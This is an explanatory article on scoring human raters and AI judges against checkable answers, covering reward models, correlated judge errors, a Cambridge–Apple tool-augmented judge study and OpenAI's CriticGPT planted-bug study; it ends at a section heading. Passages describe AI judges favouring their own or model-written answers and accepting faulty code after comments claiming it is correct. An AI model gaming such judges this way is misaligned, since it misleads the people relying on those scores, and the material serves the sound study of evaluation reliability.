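# Human raters and AI judges scored against checkable answers in math, code and factual questions

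## How raters and AI judges are scored against a known answer

Developers train language models partly on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, called a *preference pair*. The better response is chosen by either a *rater*, a person paid to judge model responses, or an *AI judge*, a language model prompted or trained to judge other models' responses. Over many thousands of these choices, the model shifts towards the kind of response that wins. Developers also use raters and AI judges to evaluate finished models, so poor judgments can distort both training and evaluation.

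Researchers can score human raters and AI judges on prompts with checkable answers. They can run a program to see whether its output is right, work out a sum, or use an encyclopedia to answer most questions about dates. For most prompts, such as a request for a condolence letter, no one can prove that a judge chose the wrong response. The best-known experiments with checkable answers date from 2024 and used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their figures describe the judges of that year.

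### Preference pairs and reward models

Some raters are crowdworkers, who pick up short tasks on an online platform, and others are contractors on longer engagements. According to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, and vendors manage those workforces for the companies that buy the data. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Users also provide labels, unpaid, when a chat application shows them two replies and asks which they prefer. AI judges provide labels too, but their share of the labels for the latest models is not public. A *critic model* instead writes a critique pointing out errors in a response, which a rater may read before deciding.

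Developers use the finished pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability P of each recorded choice, with a penalty of −ln P for each pair. If the two responses have equal scores, P is 50% and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 2 points, P is 88% and the penalty falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the penalty is 2.13, and the next training step raises its score and lowers the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every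 score doesn't change it. Developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, and this step gives *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) its name.

The penalty does not depend on whether the chosen response is true. Suppose that on pairs of a certain kind, raters pick the correct response 90% of the time. The penalty is then lowest when the correct response scores ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, higher than the wrong one. If raters pick the correct response only 60% of the time, the best-fitting lead shrinks to about 0.4 points. If they instead pick the wrong response 60% of the time, perhaps because it is longer and sounds more confident, the wrong response leads by about 0.4 points. Scattered mistakes therefore weaken the signal, while mistakes that most raters share can reverse it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the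 example of a labeler who rewards confidence in a wrong answer to explain why preference labels are judgements and not ground truth.

Lambert points out that a rater can do a good job and still choose an incorrect response, because both responses may be wrong and the rater picks the less wrong one. Researchers who want to score raters on correctness therefore build pairs in which exactly one response is correct.

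### Accuracy and agreement

*Ground truth* is the label researchers score a judgement against. *Accuracy* is the share of judgements that match the ground truth. *Agreement* is the share that match another rater's judgements, whether or not either rater is right.

Two raters in a hurry might compare two responses to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" One response is a friendly paragraph explaining that it is Sydney, and the other is just the word "Canberra". If both raters choose the paragraph, they have 100% agreement with zero accuracy.

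The same thing happens less visibly over a longer run. Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same ten pairs. Both are right on the first five, only Ann is right on the sixth, only Ben is right on the seventh, and both are wrong on the last three. Each pair has only one wrong choice, so they agree whenever both are wrong. Each is 60% accurate, yet they agree on eight pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 52% (0.6 × 0.6 for both right, plus 0.4 × 0.4 for both wrong).

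AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would bring. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on preference pairs with trusted labels. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

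An AI judge's verdict is a poor substitute for the known answer when scoring another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tried this substitution. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had arrived at the same wrong answer itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. A related problem is *self-preference*, an AI judge's tendency to favour text written by itself or by a similar model.

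Papers use "agreement" in different senses. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) use it to mean accuracy against ground-truth labels. Elsewhere it often means that a judge matched some crowdworkers. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that anyone choosing a judge should want accuracy against ground truth, and that statistics such as Cohen's kappa instead measure how consistent two labelers are with each other after a correction for chance.

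### Where the known answers come from

Researchers get ground truth mainly from unit tests, known final answers, planted errors and gold labels, each of which is sometimes wrong.

For code, the standard source of known answers is unit tests, small programs that run the response on chosen inputs and compare its output with the correct output. A wrong program can pass if no test triggers its bug. Researchers call the share of wrong responses that pass the *false positive rate*, and they use the same term for raters and judges who accept wrong responses. Adding tests can lower this rate and never raises it, but *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) explains that added tests can also fail correct programs, for instance when an input is so large that a correct but slow program runs out of time. In a sample from that project, generated tests lowered the false positive rate on 120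 of the 257 problems that received them. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds both kinds of mistake in tests taken from real software projects, where programmers often wrote the tests for one specific fix.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) covers 216 repaired programs that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution. Reviewers rejected four of them, or 1.85%. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it divides by the number of programs that passed, whereas the false positive rate defined above divides by the number of wrong programs. If the tests had caught 36 other wrong programs, that rate would be 4 out of 40, or 10%. The 1.85% figure therefore means that a pass is usually trustworthy on this benchmark, but it doesn't show what share of wrong programs the tests miss.

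For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, a script extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. The script can mark a correct solution wrong because of small formatting differences, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *JudgeBench*. They had a second language model read the solutions and discarded the cases where the model and the script disagreed. Matching also ignores the working, so a solution in which two errors cancel out counts as correct, and a rater who objects to the errors may lose a point for it. Some researchers show the judge the known answer, called a *reference answer*, while it grades. This makes the task much easier because the judge can compare answers instead of solving the problem, so its score is little evidence of how well it would do without one.

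A *planted error* is a mistake that researchers put into a response on purpose. For each prompt, Findeis and colleagues took two long factual answers written by a model and added false statements to one of them. Because researchers know where the planted error is, they can check whether a rater found it or objected to something else. But the model may have made its own mistakes in the "clean" answer, and a careful rater who judges one of those to be worse than the planted error is counted as wrong. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make naturally, and researchers can't tell which from the label.

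The remaining kind of known answer is the *gold label*, which people set by careful checking when no automatic test will work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe the proper method as consensus among experts or extensive quality control. They add that experts are expensive and that researchers commonly use the combined answers of several ordinary annotators instead. The score then measures agreement again, since a mistake that most of the annotators share is treated as the truth. Kohli's study used the most common label from an unusually large group, 100 annotators per item. On some items those annotators split almost evenly between the three possible labels, and a judge that chose the second most common label there was hardly wrong in the way that a failed program is wrong.

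When several judges agree with one another more than with the labels, that alone does not show that the judges are at fault. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern for two kinds of AI judge and lists several possible causes, including shared training, over-literal reading of the rubric, unwritten grading conventions and disagreement among the human raters. Its data were not enough to tell these causes apart.

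Wrong labels also put a ceiling on the score. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, a judge whose true accuracy on pairs is *a* will score

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

because it loses the points where it was right and the label wrong, and gains a few where both were wrong. With 5% bad labels a perfect judge scores 95%, and a judge that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. If the label errors are not random, and the judge is drawn to the same mistakes as the people who set the labels, it can score above its true accuracy.

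### Ties, majority votes and swapped orders

Two studies can use the same pairs and the same raters and still publish different scores because they treat ties differently. Suppose a rater picks the correct response in 60 of 100 pairs, picks the wrong one in 20, and calls the other 20 ties. The rater scores 75% if ties are left out, 60% if they count as errors, and 70% if each earns half a point. Findeis and colleagues left ties out of the main score they reported for people, while Hossain and colleagues counted tied votes as errors. In one of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, five small models judged each pair with two prompts, giving ten votes per pair. The ten votes were right 63% of the time on average, but the majority vote scored only 60.3%, so it appeared less accurate than a typical voter. About 13% of the pairs had tied five to five, and half a point for each would have raised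 the majority's score to roughly 67%.

Majority voting usually improves accuracy if the raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently. Three independent raters who are each 70% accurate reach 78.4% by majority: all three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two with probability 0.441. The Marquis de Condorcet published this reasoning in 1785 as part of his jury theorem. Voting lowers accuracy when raters are worse than chance, so three raters at 40% fall to 35.2%. A majority score therefore describes the panel and can mislead readers who take it for the accuracy of one rater.

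Shared mistakes eat up most of the gain. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli measured ρ = 0.39 for the nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and roughly 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes. Items that were hard for every model explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. The formula behind the 2.2 figure measures lost information, and Hossain and colleagues warn against using it to predict the majority's accuracy.

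AI judges may also favor the response that appears first, or the one that appears second, regardless of content. Researchers usually check for this with a *position swap*, in which they show the judge the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They can then average the two results or give credit only if the judge picks the correct response both times.

The stricter rule lowers the score expected from chance from 50% to 25%. A judge that flips a coin is right half the time in a single order, and because the flips are independent, the probability of being right in both orders is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Tan and colleagues give credit only for consistent choices in JudgeBench but describe 50% as random guessing, so a judge that scores 50% on their scale is doing much better than a coin. A judge that always picks the first response averages 50% across the two orders but scores 0% under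 the stricter rule.

For a judge with some skill, the strict score depends on how often its mistakes in the two orders fall on the same pairs. A judge that is right 80% of the time in each order would score 80% if it fails on the same pairs both times, 64% if its failures are independent, and only 60% if it never fails on the same pair twice.

### From single responses to pairs

In many studies, human raters see one response rather than a pair and judge whether it is correct. This gives two numbers. *T* is the share of correct responses that the rater accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong responses that the rater accepts, or the false positive rate. To compare such a study with one that uses pairs, we can suppose that the rater sees one correct and one wrong response and judges each separately. If the rater accepts only one, they pick it. Otherwise, they pick at random. The table shows the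 calculation for *T* = 80% and *F* = 65%.

| Correct response | Wrong response | Probability | With T = 80%, F = 65% | Chance of picking the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts | rejects | T(1 − F) | 28% | 1 |
| accepts | accepts | TF | 52% | 1/2 |
| rejects | rejects | (1 − T)(1 − F) | 7% | 1/2 |
| rejects | accepts | (1 − T)F | 13% | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance in the last column and adding up gives

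T(1 − F) + TF/2 + (1 − T)(1 − F)/2 = 1/2 + (T − F)/2

The terms in TF cancel, so the score on pairs depends only on the difference between T and F. Someone who accepts everything has T = F = 100% and scores 50%. The rater in the table accepts 80% of correct responses and 65% of wrong ones, and scores 28% + 26% + 3.5% = 57.5%. This rater has no preference in 59% of pairs, and a study that dropped those ties would report 28 out of 41, or 68%.

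In medical testing, T − F is called Youden's J, and statisticians call 1/2 + J/2 balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for judges that look at one response at a time, because plain accuracy depends on the mix of responses. The rater with T = 80% and F = 65% would have a plain accuracy of 75.5% on a set where nine responses in ten are correct, and 57.5% on an even mix. In one of their examples, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 contain one. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that never reported a violation would have a higher plain accuracy than either, at 91.7%. They also show that the difference a judge measures between two models is the real difference multiplied by J. With J = 15%, two models whose rates of correct answers differ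 by 10 points will seem to differ by 1.5 points.

The conversion holds even if the rater's judgments of the two responses are correlated. When ties are broken at random, her average score depends only on how often she accepts correct responses (T) and wrong ones (F). Suppose a lenient mood leads her to accept both responses or a strict one to reject both, so that she never accepts the wrong response without the correct one. She then accepts both in 65% of pairs, only the correct one in 15%, and neither in 20%. She gets 15% from the pairs where she accepts only the correct response and 42.5% from random tie-breaks in the other 85%, for the same total of 57.5%.

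The conversion fails when seeing the two responses together changes the verdicts. If one solution ends in 42 and the other in 45, a rater who would have passed either on its own now knows that at least one is wrong, and can look for the line where they diverge. That should raise pairwise accuracy above the formula's value. Accuracy could also fall below it if a terse correct answer looks careless next to a long, polished wrong one.

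Real raters don't settle ties by tossing a coin. If the rater in the table chose the longer response whenever she had a tie, and the wrong response was the longer one in 60% of those pairs, her accuracy would drop from 57.5% to 51.6%. If she chose the response she felt more confident in, her accuracy might well rise. T and F also have to be measured on the same questions, because the two responses in a pair answer the same question. Models answer easy questions correctly more often, so a study that collects whatever responses a model gives will tend to measure T on easy questions and F on hard ones. If the rater accepts only 70% of correct responses to the hard questions, her accuracy on pairs from those questions is 52.5%.

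## Facts, programs and sums in preference pairs: the Apple and Cambridge study

Findeis and colleagues at the University of Cambridge and Apple scored AI judges on three sets of preference pairs for which the researchers knew the better response. They also scored people on one of the sets. Both the AI judges and the people compared two responses at a time, so their scores can be compared without conversion.

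The group made new pairs because AI judges were already right on almost all of the old ones. RewardBench, a widely used collection of preference pairs, has some subsets that pair a correct program with a faulty one on short programming exercises. A simple judge built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, was right on more than 97% of those. Each subset has 164 pairs, so the judge got at most five wrong in each.

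### Building the pairs

The factual pairs start from 100 prompts in LongFact, a list of questions that call for long factual answers. For each prompt, GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote two answers of roughly five or eight sentences. The researchers then gave one answer one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, while trying to keep its style the same. They corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other answer.

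One question asks what inspired the design of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Both answers cite Romanesque architecture and date construction from 1173 to 1372. One says the tower has nine stories, and the other correctly says eight. A rater who doesn't know the number of stories has little basis for choosing between the answers, since they are similar in length and tone.

The programming pairs come from APPS, a collection of problems with unit tests and, for most problems, a working Python solution. The researchers kept the 310 problems at the hardest level, competition problems, that had a solution, and used that solution as the correct response in each pair. For the wrong response, they had the June 2023 version of GPT-4 write programs for each problem until one failed.

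The math pairs come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The researchers kept 116 problems that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and paired each wrong answer with the reference solution. In one problem, Carlos spends $90 to plant a lemon tree and then clears $7.50 a year from it, and the task is to find how many years pass before he starts earning money. GPT-4o divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12. The reference solution starts with the same division but adds a year, because after 12 years Carlos has only broken even, and gives 13.

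### The judges and their tools

The judges without tools differ mainly in their prompts. The simplest has the model pick the better of two texts. A longer one, from the ArenaHard benchmark, has the model write its own answer first and then compare the two responses with it. The third is the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompt. The underlying models are GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

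In the judge with tools, a language model first fills in a short questionnaire about each response, covering whether it contains facts that a web search could check, whether running code would help, and whether it includes arithmetic that needs careful checking. The answers determine which tools run. If no tool suits either response, the pair goes to one of the ordinary judges. If tools suit only one response, a coin toss determines whether the pair goes to an ordinary judge.

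The tools then examine each response separately:

- The fact checker splits the response into single statements and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It has nine stories" would become "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine stories". It runs up to three web searches per statement, and the model decides whether the results support it. The output is a list of statements, each with a check mark or a cross. Nothing vets the web pages themselves, so a false statement can pass if the search turns up a page that repeats it.
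- The code checker passes the program to OpenAI's code interpreter, a service in which a model can write and run code. The instructions tell the model to treat the program as a student's work and to think of unit tests for it. It has to invent these tests, because it doesn't receive the ones that come with APPS. Only its last conclusion goes on to the next step.
- The math checker uses the same service with instructions for a math tutor, who is to write and run code that validates the answer. The researchers added it after early trials in which the code checker did poorly on math.

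Finally, the model reads the prompt, both responses and the tool results, then writes a short justification and picks the better response, with no option to declare a tie.

The table gives the scores reported for individual judges. The last two rows come from RewardMATH, an existing set of 483 math problems that the group used as a further test.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
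| Factual answers | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, plain prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 88% | 93% |

### People and judges on the factual pairs

Three non-expert human raters judged the factual pairs. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the better answer in 76.83% of the rest. They were right on about 63% of all pairs (0.82 × 76.83%) and wrong on 19%. If each tie earns half a point, their score is 63% + 9% = 72%.

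The plain prompt and the judge with tools don't allow ties, so 72% is the fairer human score to compare with theirs. It assumes that raters forced to choose would do no better than chance on the pairs they had called tied. If their faint suspicions about those pairs were usually right, their score would rise towards 77%. It couldn't pass 81% even if every forced choice were correct.

Whether GPT-4o beats people here depends on its prompt. It scored 63% with the plain prompt, below the people's 72%, and 78% with the ArenaHard prompt, which has it write its own answer first. The model's knowledge was the same both times. Perhaps writing an answer first leads it to recall the right number of stories before it reads a wrong one, though the study didn't test that.

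Web search raised the plain judge's score by 18 points and the ArenaHard judge's by only 2, because the ArenaHard prompt had already produced most of the improvement that search could provide. With search, the two judges are nearly the same system. Once a tool runs, the original prompt plays no part in the decision, and on the factual pairs the system went back to that prompt only 2.2% of the time.

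There are only 100 factual pairs, so each judge's score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. Findeis and colleagues averaged five runs of each judge, which evens out the judges' randomness but doesn't reduce the error from having so few pairs. The 18-point gain is too large to put down to chance, but the differences between 78%, 80% and the human raters' 77% could easily be due to chance.

The human figure is also an average for individual raters. If three people were each right on 72% of the pairs and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right on about 81%, the same as the best judge. In practice, the majority vote would probably be right less often.

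The researchers suggest that people did worse than the judges with search because of time limits and fatigue, and they cite earlier evidence that assertive wording makes people notice fewer factual errors. They don't report how long the annotators had or whether the annotators could look things up. If they couldn't, the study compared people working from memory with a model that had a search engine. The planted errors, such as wrong dates, are also easy to settle with a search, whereas an answer that misleads by leaving something out contains no false statement to mark as wrong.

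### Worse than a coin on programs

Without tools, the judges scored between 26% and 42% on the programming pairs. Random guessing on 310 pairs would score between 44% and 56% about 19 times in 20, so even the best judge did reliably worse than chance.

A judge that understood nothing about code should score about 50%, so one that scores 26% must be favouring something that goes along with being wrong. An obvious candidate is GPT-4's style, since GPT-4 wrote every wrong program in these pairs and every correct one is an existing reference solution. A script that could recognise that style and always chose the other program would score 100% without running any code. Reversing all the answers of the judge that scored 26% would give a score of 74%, which is higher than the judges in the table reached by running the programs.

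The only programming pair that Findeis and colleagues print shows how the styles can differ. GPT-4's program uses x for the given number and y for the answer, as the problem statement does. The reference solution uses contest shorthand, with variables named a, b, c and d and an unusual way of reading the input. A judge that favored the more readable program would wrongly pick GPT-4's.

Because style and correctness go together in these pairs, the score can't tell us how much the judge understood. Suppose it recognises the correct program in a share *c* of pairs, and in the rest it picks GPT-4's program with probability *g*. Its score is

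c + (1 − c)(1 − g)

A score of 31% could come from a judge that never recognises the correct program and picks GPT-4's 69% of the time. It could equally come from a judge that recognises the correct program in 20% of pairs and picks GPT-4's in 86% of the others. To tell these judges apart, researchers could pair a correct program from GPT-4 with a faulty one from a person in half the cases. The effect of style would then cancel out, and the first judge would score 50% and the second 60%.

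Running code raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 31% to 71%, a gain of 40 points. By the same calculation, if the judge couldn't tell which answer was correct at first and the pull of style stayed the same, running the code must have settled about 58% of the pairs. On pairs with balanced styles, such a judge would go from 50% to 79%, a gain of 29 points. Running the code clearly helped, but some of the 40 points came from overriding a style preference that usually led to the wrong answer in these pairs.

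Some labels may also be wrong. Since the researchers kept generating programs until one failed, they could have labeled a correct GPT-4 program as wrong because of a faulty test. On problems this hard, that can't have happened often enough to explain the 26%.

### Why the judges may have favored GPT-4's programs

Findeis and colleagues suggest self-preference as a possible reason. All the judges were OpenAI models related to the version of GPT-4 that had written the programs, though none was that exact version.

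Later work gives reason to doubt that the judges were showing self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how likely it was to vote for its own wrong answer over a better one. They then swapped in another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. Across nine datasets and 16 models, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap. On a reading comprehension test, two of the three judges voted for other models' wrong answers slightly more often than for their own.

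Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of this to uncertainty, since a judge that can't solve a problem chooses more or less at random. Random choices would have produced 50% on the APPS pairs, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation there. Something made the judges favour the GPT-4 programs, but it may not have been that they recognised a related model's work.

AI judges may prefer model-written code in general. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compared eight models' verdicts on single functions with the results of unit tests. Some of the functions were human-written reference solutions, and the rest came from the same eight models. The best judge, GPT-4-Turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones, which converts to 61% accuracy on pairs of one correct and one wrong function. It accepted only 53% of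 the human-written functions, though all of them were correct.

The paper describes this as underrating human code. Some underrating was inevitable, because a judge that sees only correct functions can err only by rejecting one, so the size of the gap between human and model code is more informative. If GPT-4-Turbo accepted 72% of all correct functions but only 53% of the human-written ones, it must have accepted more than 72% of the model-written ones. Part of that gap may be due to difficulty, since models mostly solve the easier problems and the human-written solutions also cover the hard ones.

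These figures also allow a rough imitation of the APPS pairs. Every wrong function in the Java set came from a model, so pairing one with a correct human-written function gives an expected score of

1/2 + (53% − 50%)/2 = 51.5%

That is about ten points below the 61% for correct functions of all kinds, and close to chance. It is still higher than 42% and 26%, so the harder problems or the side-by-side comparison may have lowered those two figures further. GPT-4-Turbo was also the only one of the eight models to rate its own functions more generously than those of other models, but the effect was negligible.

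*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) changed how programs looked but not what they did, by renaming variables or adding claims that the code was correct. Judges that had rejected a faulty program sometimes accepted it after such a claim was added. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) leaves model-written comments out of its training pairs because they can make faulty code "sound right". Surface features can therefore influence AI judges of code, but neither paper shows which feature influenced them on the APPS pairs.

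The evidence that more reasoning helps judges is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that judges favor their own wrong answers particularly when they do badly on the problem, and that long reasoning before the verdict reduces this. Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit from step-by-step reasoning once they applied their swap. GPT-4o still scored 38% on the APPS pairs with the ArenaHard prompt, which instructs the judge to work out its own answer first.

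The study compares people with AI judges only on the 100 factual pairs. No people judged the programming or math pairs, so the scores below 50% are not evidence that people would have done better. A person who can't follow a competition program may also choose the tidier-looking one.

### Math problems that GPT-4o had failed

The judges scored only around 56% on the 116 GSM8K pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so a judge at 56% may have been guessing. Tools raised some scores, but GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools beat every judge that had tools.

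Those numbers are a poor measure of how accurate AI judges are on grade-school math in general, because the researchers had picked the problems that GPT-4o got wrong. If such problems made up a tenth of a larger set, and the judge was right on 95% of the other pairs, its score on the whole set would be 91%. The 56% would be its score on only the tenth that is hardest for GPT-4o in particular. In each pair from these problems, one of the two responses contains a mistake that GPT-4o has already made.

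The ArenaHard prompt did best here, which is a little surprising because it makes the model solve the problem again before judging. Some of the original failures may have been slips that the model didn't repeat. A single wrong answer doesn't show whether the model slipped or can't solve the problem.

The RewardMATH results support the view that the choice of problems mattered. To build these pairs, the researchers picked one of nine wrong solutions at random for each problem, without selecting for GPT-4o's failures. Tools raised the plain judge's score from 75% to 93% and the ArenaHard judge's from 88% to 93%. The tool scores come from a single run, but a gain of 17 points on 483 pairs is far outside the margin of error.

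The GSM8K pairs share a weakness with the APPS pairs. The correct response is always the reference solution and the wrong one always comes from GPT-4o, so a judge's preference for either style would change its score. Label errors matter less, because the two that the researchers found among the 116 pairs can shift a score by less than 2 points. The researchers looked for errors by comparing the set with published lists of GSM8K mistakes, then solving the remaining problems by hand. On both mislabeled pairs, the judges with tools consistently preferred GPT-4o's answer, which was correct, and were marked wrong.

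### Where tools did not help

GPT-4-class judges were already right on more than 97% of the easy programming pairs in RewardBench, and adding tools lowered their scores by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the code interpreter caused the drop. A check that is right 90% of the time can help a judge that scores 38%, but it will usually lower the score of a judge that is already at 97%.

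The researchers also tested the system on 1,554 RewardBench pairs outside its intended subjects, covering general chat and safety. No tool should apply to these pairs, and the questionnaire correctly ruled out every tool for 73.9% of them. Overall scores fell by less than 2 points. The researchers then read 30 pairs where the system had used a tool and chosen the wrong response. It had used the wrong tool in nine of them. Some of those nine involved dangerous requests for which the correct choice was the response that refused, but the system had fact-checked both responses and picked the more accurate one. The judge without tools had also been wrong on 18 of the 30 pairs, including six of the nine where the system used the wrong tool.

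When the group gave GPT-4o web search and a code interpreter, used the ordinary prompts, and let it decide when to use the tools, its scores did not improve noticeably on any set. With the ArenaHard prompt, the model often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The gains came from the fixed procedure, which makes the model check every statement or run every program before it decides.

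That finding is about GPT-4o, and developers have since used newer models with less scaffolding. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how preference data was collected for a family of reward models. Its AI judges include versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 that can search the web. They receive nearly the same written guideline as the human annotators, plus up to eight example pairs. The human guideline mentions web search and the use of language models. Repeating the factual test under those rules would compare people and AI judges who both have a search engine.

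### Later tests of people and judges on the same items

Two studies from 2026 come close to giving people and AI judges the same checkable pairs. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses 40 competition-level math questions with known answers. Three small models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged responses to these questions one at a time, not in pairs. The researchers wanted to find a model that could stand in for human raters, so they used Cohen's kappa to measure each model's agreement with the students rather than its accuracy.

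In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators made 96 comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question. They called 39 of them (41%) ties, more than twice the rate on the factual pairs in the Apple and Cambridge study. In 41 of the other 57 (72%), they preferred the answer that an AI judge had scored higher for correctness. Agreement falls to 63% if each tie counts as half a point. In the 16 comparisons where the annotator and the judge disagreed, either could have been wrong.

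## Finding bugs planted in code: OpenAI's critic study

The Apple and Cambridge study had no human judges for its programming pairs, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared people and language models as reviewers of the same faulty programs. The models found more of the bugs. The paper is the best-known evidence that models catch errors that paid reviewers miss. OpenAI ran the study and drew the human reviewers from the pool of contractors who rated responses for ChatGPT.

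The reviewers and the models both wrote critiques instead of choosing between two programs. One of the models was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques. OpenAI had studied model-written critiques two years earlier in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), where people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique.

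CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted part of the answer. In one example, a user asks for a function that opens files only inside the folder /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT writes that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. For example, the path "/safedir_private/passwords.txt" passes the check but is outside /safedir.

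### Planting the bugs

The programs came from OpenAI's RLHF data. McAleese and colleagues kept ChatGPT responses that were at least half Python by line count and used the largest block of code in each. Contractors then edited the code to add subtle bugs. In a function that returned a list of *n* empty lists, one contractor changed `[[] for _ in range(n)]` to `[[]] * n`. The new version repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one adds it to all, but it looks like a tidier way of writing the original.

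After each edit, the contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code, and this explanation became the known answer.

Contractors also had to make sure that the bug was hard for a model to find. They ran a critic model on the edited code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once. Otherwise, they tried a trickier one. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly. It also updated the critic twice along the way, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

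A second set of programs contains errors that ChatGPT made itself. For each program, an earlier rater had given the response a low score and pointed out a clear problem, which served as the known answer.

### Rating the critiques

Contractors saw a description of the known bug and rated four critiques of the same program side by side, without being told who or what had written them. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether each critique pointed out that bug, missed any other severe problem, contained a nitpick, and contained a fake problem, as well as how good it was overall. Nobody rated their own critique in the evaluation. This was necessary because contractors who did so during training gave their critiques higher marks than independent raters did.

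Contractors agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially when they had no description of a bug. The catch rates are therefore based on more consistent judgments than the preference rates.

McAleese and colleagues summarize the preferences with Elo scores, which come from chess. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale:

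P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. Ties count as half a win.

### Training the critic

OpenAI trained CriticGPT with the usual RLHF method, using critiques in place of ordinary responses. The person who had planted a bug in a program compared three model-written critiques of that program and one based on their own explanation of the bug, giving each an overall rating. The reward model learned to predict these ratings.

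Contractors can rate a critique more reliably when they have just planted a bug in the code, because they can see at once whether the critique found it. With unfamiliar code, they may not know whether an obscure complaint is correct or whether the critique has missed something worse. Critics that OpenAI trained without planted bugs did much worse, though the researchers measured this only with an evaluation by GPT-4.

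CriticGPT also uses a search when it writes. The program forces the model to start a new quotation from the code, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one candidate critique comments on two passages and has a reward score of 3.0, and another comments on four and has a score of 2.5. The first wins if there is no bonus, but a bonus of 0.5 per passage puts the second ahead, 4.5 to 4.0. Raising the bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. The version in the main results quotes four passages on average.

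### What people and models caught

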